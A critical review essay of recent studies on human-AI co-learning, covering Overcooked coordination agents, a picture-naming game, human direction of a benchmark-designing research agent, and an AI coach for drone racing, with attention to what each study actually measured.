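*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews 77 papers from searches that ended in January 2024, and labels 69 of them "two-way", meaning that person and machine adapt to each other. The label describes what a paper is about, not what it measured. The review's table gives no number of participants for 20 of the 69, and several of those only set out a concept. It gives zero for another, which tested a controller for a prosthetic leg on a simulated user.

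Kumar and colleagues don't count the studies that measured change in both parties. The closest figure they give is for learning rates, which two of the 77 studies reported, compared with 24 that reported effectiveness and 15 that reported efficiency. Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a paper's reported accuracy was that of the finished task or of the algorithm. Fifteen studies had fewer than ten participants.

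In robot cross-training, an early method from 2013, the person and the robot swap roles during practice. For example, a cook might chop while a robot stirs, then trade places with it, so that the robot can observe how she wants the stirring done and she can see how it expects the chopping to be done. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi et al., 2025) describes this kind of training as promoting shared mental models, which are matching expectations about how the team will work. These expectations make the team better, but they may not help either partner in another team.

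### An AI that expects its partner to adapt

Agents that practise only with copies of themselves learn habits that people don't share. Developers often respond by training an agent with many different partners. But each partner usually sticks to one strategy, whereas people change theirs in response to the AI. If the person and the AI keep giving way to each other, they may never settle on a plan.

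Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, train an agent for such partners in three levels.

1. Level 0 consists of fixed, hand-designed players that take no account of their partner.
2. Level 1 agents train with these players. They can't know in advance which recipe a partner will make, so they learn to find out and adapt. They stand in for adaptable people.
3. The level 2 agent, which will work with real people, trains with several level 1 agents that no longer learn.

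Only one partner learns at a time, which is meant to stop the two from inventing a private code. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code can arise, but they make the strong assumption that some policy does as well with every training partner as if it had known from the start which one it would meet. If identifying the partner takes time and delay hurts performance, no such policy may exist. The proof also depends heavily on how it defines a private code. A code counts as private only if it fails with every other good way of playing, so an agent that plays well with an ordinary partner can't have one.

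The researchers tested the method in a version of Overcooked with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen, and the players can't talk. The table shows how often six agent designs completed a dish with new level 1 partners, first after training only with fixed partners and then after nested training.

| Agent design | Fixed partners | Nested training |
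|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every design did better after nested training, although the gain for PACE and LILI was not significant in a partner-by-partner comparison. NestRL's own design came only fourth after nested training, so the choice of training partners seems to matter more than the design. The test was favourable because the researchers made the new partners in the same way as the training partners.

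The agents also learned to divide up the roles. Level 1 agents chose a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level 2 agent learned to choose first, and when it did, its partner adopted its recipe in 84% of episodes. In another version, where each partner could make only some of the recipes, the level 2 agent picked up one ingredient and held it, as if to check whether its partner could use it. When the partner couldn't, the agent switched in 61% of cases to a recipe the partner could make.

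Twenty-five people then played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. They also rated NestRL as more adaptive, at 4.4 out of 7 compared with 2.6 for PACE. But they played with PACE as originally trained. PACE with nested training had matched NestRL in simulation, so the study doesn't show which of the two designs is better for people.

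It is also unclear whether the agent or the person adapted. The delivery rate rose over each round of five episodes with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE, and Biswas and colleagues credit the NestRL agent with adapting to the person. But that agent had learned to lead, so people may instead have learned to follow it, which would also raise the delivery rate. The study measured the team's success, not whether the players became better cooks or would do better with another partner.

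Following the agent's lead was harmless here because every recipe was worth the same. If a cook wanted curry, an assistant that started soup and waited for her to join in would serve her badly. Biswas and colleagues leave such hidden goals, which are the subject of assistance games, to future research.

### Agreeing on names for things neither can fully see

Okumura and colleagues tracked both the person and the AI in an online game where the two sorted ten pictures of notched circles into three groups. The person saw each circle's size, brightness and notch angle, while the AI received its brightness and colour. The true groups overlapped in the information each had, so neither could sort the pictures reliably alone. They took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for a picture, and the other partner accepted or rejected each proposal. They did this 200 times in all.

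The AI decided in one of three ways. In one version it weighed each proposal against its own evidence, accepting with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(c \mid \text{proposed name})}{P(c \mid \text{current name})}\right)$$

where c is the category in which the AI has privately placed the picture. Suppose it has placed a picture in a bluish category and currently calls it B, and 60% of the pictures it calls B are bluish. The person proposes A. If only 30% of the pictures called A are bluish, the AI accepts half the time. If 80% are, it always accepts. In theory, when both players follow this rule for long enough, they use each name as often as a single observer who could see everything would. The other two versions accepted every proposal or rejected every proposal.

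The table compares the results with the true groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

| How the AI treated the person's proposals | People | Person's categories, start → end | AI's names, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed the evidence | 26 | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.06 → 0.61 |
| Always accepted | 20 | 0.39 → 0.47 | −0.04 → 0.47 |
| Always rejected | 23 | 0.34 → 0.32 | −0.06 → 0.40 |

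Even the AI that rejected everything reached 0.40 by learning from its own data, so much of the AI's improvement needed no help from a person. The evidence-weighing AI's lead over the one that always accepted was not statistically significant. Its lead over the one that always rejected was significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.017), but not after (p = 0.075).

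Better evidence comes from comparing the AI's names with those that an observer with both views would use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.77 when the AI weighed the evidence, 0.72 when it always accepted and 0.47 when it always rejected. The match was clearly closer in the first two groups, so information from the person did improve the AI's names. Its private categories were about equally accurate in all three groups.

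The evidence that people improved is much weaker. None of the differences between the three groups was significant, and the group whose partner rejected everything had started with the lowest score. The researchers also excluded 21 of their 90 recruits for inactivity or not following the instructions. They give the example of never changing a category or name, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people who learned nothing.

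People responded to the evidence roughly as the theory predicts. In the fitted model, they accepted about 20% of proposals when the formula gave a probability of 0 and about 85% when it gave 1. This helps explain how the pair could pool what they saw, but it doesn't show that people were better at sorting after the game.

### Directing a research agent

The case for co-improvement depends on people having something to add to AI research. Li and colleagues tested this with AutoBenchmark, in which an agent designs a benchmark for other research agents. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks and used AI models' attempts to revise them over ten rounds. A benchmark can't show further progress once the best models score near 100, so a lower score is better if the tasks are fair. A language model reviewed each version for fairness and rejected those with faults such as leaked answers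 or impossible tasks.

The researchers varied how much direction a person gave at the start. They then tested Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, on the best version from each run.

| What the benchmark tests | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| A subject the agent chose | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether authors have answered a reviewer's criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
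| The same | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas already known to fail | One sentence | 90.7 |
| The same | Detailed | 84.4 |

The unaided score of 98.0 comes from a single run on a different subject, so the subject may explain its difference from the other scores as much as the lack of direction does. Comparing brief and detailed direction on the same subject is fairer. But the detailed instructions came with sources that a person had selected, and the quality of those sources may have mattered more than the instructions.

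In another run, the agent was building a benchmark on bugs that quietly make a model's training worse, and after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92 on it. Li and colleagues then split the run in two and, in one branch, told the agent to set jobs that last several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by testing how the code behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from that branch and 88.1 on the best from the other. Nemotron, an outside model, scored 48.8 and 83.8. Because the agent, subject and sources were the same in both branches, this is better evidence that human guidance helped, though it comes from one split of one run with ten tasks.

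In these experiments, people improved what the agent produced. The researchers didn't train the agent on people's advice, so nothing suggests that it would design a harder benchmark without help next time. They also didn't test whether directing the agent made anyone a better researcher. The results support only one part of the case for co-improvement, the claim that people still have something to add. Li and colleagues expect this pattern to change as models improve.

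### What the person keeps

A person can do well with an AI's help and learn little from it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bastani and colleagues, who found that unrestricted access to a general-purpose language model could improve people's performance while they had it and make them do worse once it was gone. An assistant designed for teaching, which left more of the thinking to the learner, avoided much of this harm.

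This is the most direct evidence that ordinary AI help can leave people less able to work alone. But it concerns people who were still learning and learned less than they might have. It doesn't show whether experienced cooks or programmers lose skills they already have after years of using an assistant.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues looked for habits that go with better results. In two studies, one using Connect Four and the other Othello, 250 people solved an endgame puzzle with a chat assistant, then solved similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, the best next move each time, so the quality of its advice varied little, but people could still ask for it in different ways.

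People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). People also tended to play better later when the assistant explained the current position (0.23) and worse when it supplied the next move (−0.24). The two patterns are connected, because how people asked affected the kind of help they got.

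Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for about 13% of the variation in how people ranked. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who already understands a position has more to say about it. The researchers tried to allow for this by recording each person's first move before the assistant became available, but a single move is a rough measure of ability. They also excluded people who were already good at the game and those who wrote poor prompts. Testing whether thinking aloud causes better play would require randomly assigning some people to think aloud.

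### An AI rewarded for what people can do alone

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, make the person's own skill the goal of training. Their AI teaches people to fly racing drones in a simulator by mixing its commands with theirs:

$$a = \lambda\, a_{\text{expert}} + (1 - \lambda)\, a_{\text{learner}}$$

The drone's steering is a weighted average of the learner's input and an expert program's, where λ is the program's weight. If the learner steers 10 degrees to the left and the program would steer 30, a λ of 0.25 makes the drone steer 15. λ ranges from 0, where the learner has full control, to 1, where the program does. The coach can set λ separately for each control and change it from moment to moment.

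An ordinary copilot would choose λ to get the best lap now. The coach's objective is how well the learner would do if it stopped helping:

$$r^{\text{coach}}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k\, r^{\text{task}}_{t+k} \;\middle|\; \text{no help from now on}\right]$$

Unlike in an assistance game, Wang and colleagues deliberately give the learner and the coach different rewards, because the learner wants a fast lap and may be happy to rely on the coach to get it. The coach may therefore let her miss a gate if she will learn from it.

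Calculating this objective throughout training would be slow, so the researchers reward the coach for each increase in a simulated learner's skill. They prove that a coach that is more likely to raise skill at every level also does at least as well on the original objective, provided that greater skill never makes people worse at flying alone. The simulated learners choose actions using the formula with the rationality parameter β. Because β rises with skill, beginners act almost at random. Successes help beginners most, while failures help learners more once they are skilled.

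The researchers assumed these rules instead of measuring them, so the coach could have learned to teach in ways that don't suit real students. The trial with 33 real people is reassuring, because after 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by an average of 27.9% with this coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% with two other AI coaches. At those rates, a 60-second lap would drop to about 43 seconds with this coach and to about 53 or 56 with the others.

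An AI can help people learn faster when its training rewards how well they perform on their own. But such an AI also withholds help that the learner might want. This suits someone taking flying lessons, but a cook with guests arriving in ten minutes may care more about getting dinner right than learning from a mistake. An assistant meant for both would have to find out whether a user wants to learn or just get the task done.

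### Testing the partners apart

The table sets out what each study measured.

| Study | The team | The AI | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, Overcooked | Dishes delivered | Adaptation, inferred from the team's results | Ratings of workload and of the AI |
| Okumura and colleagues, naming game | Match with an observer who has both views | Names and categories, before and after | Categories, before and after |
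| Li and colleagues, AutoBenchmark | Quality of the benchmark | No training on the advice | Not measured |
| Li, Bianchi and colleagues, board games | Play with the assistant | Not measured | Later play alone |
| Wang and colleagues, drone racing | Not the aim | Trained beforehand in simulation | Change in lap times |

Only the naming game study measured change in both people and AI, and it found a clear benefit only for the AI. The strongest evidence of human improvement comes from the drone study, where the AI had finished its training before it worked with the learners. People and AI systems can evidently each gain from working with the other in some settings, but none of these studies shows the mutual improvement that supporters of co-learning and co-improvement expect.

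A better test would follow human-AI pairs for several months as they do work they would be doing anyway. At the start and the end, the researchers would test each pair together, each person alone, each person with an unfamiliar AI, and each AI with an unfamiliar person. Some people would do the same work without AI, to show how much people improve through practice alone. Others would work with an AI that never updates, to show whether learning by the AI adds anything.

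If the pairs improved but neither member did better alone or with a new partner, the gain would come from habits they had built together. That would still be useful, but developers often replace their models, and the cook would be back to 60 minutes as soon as they replaced hers.
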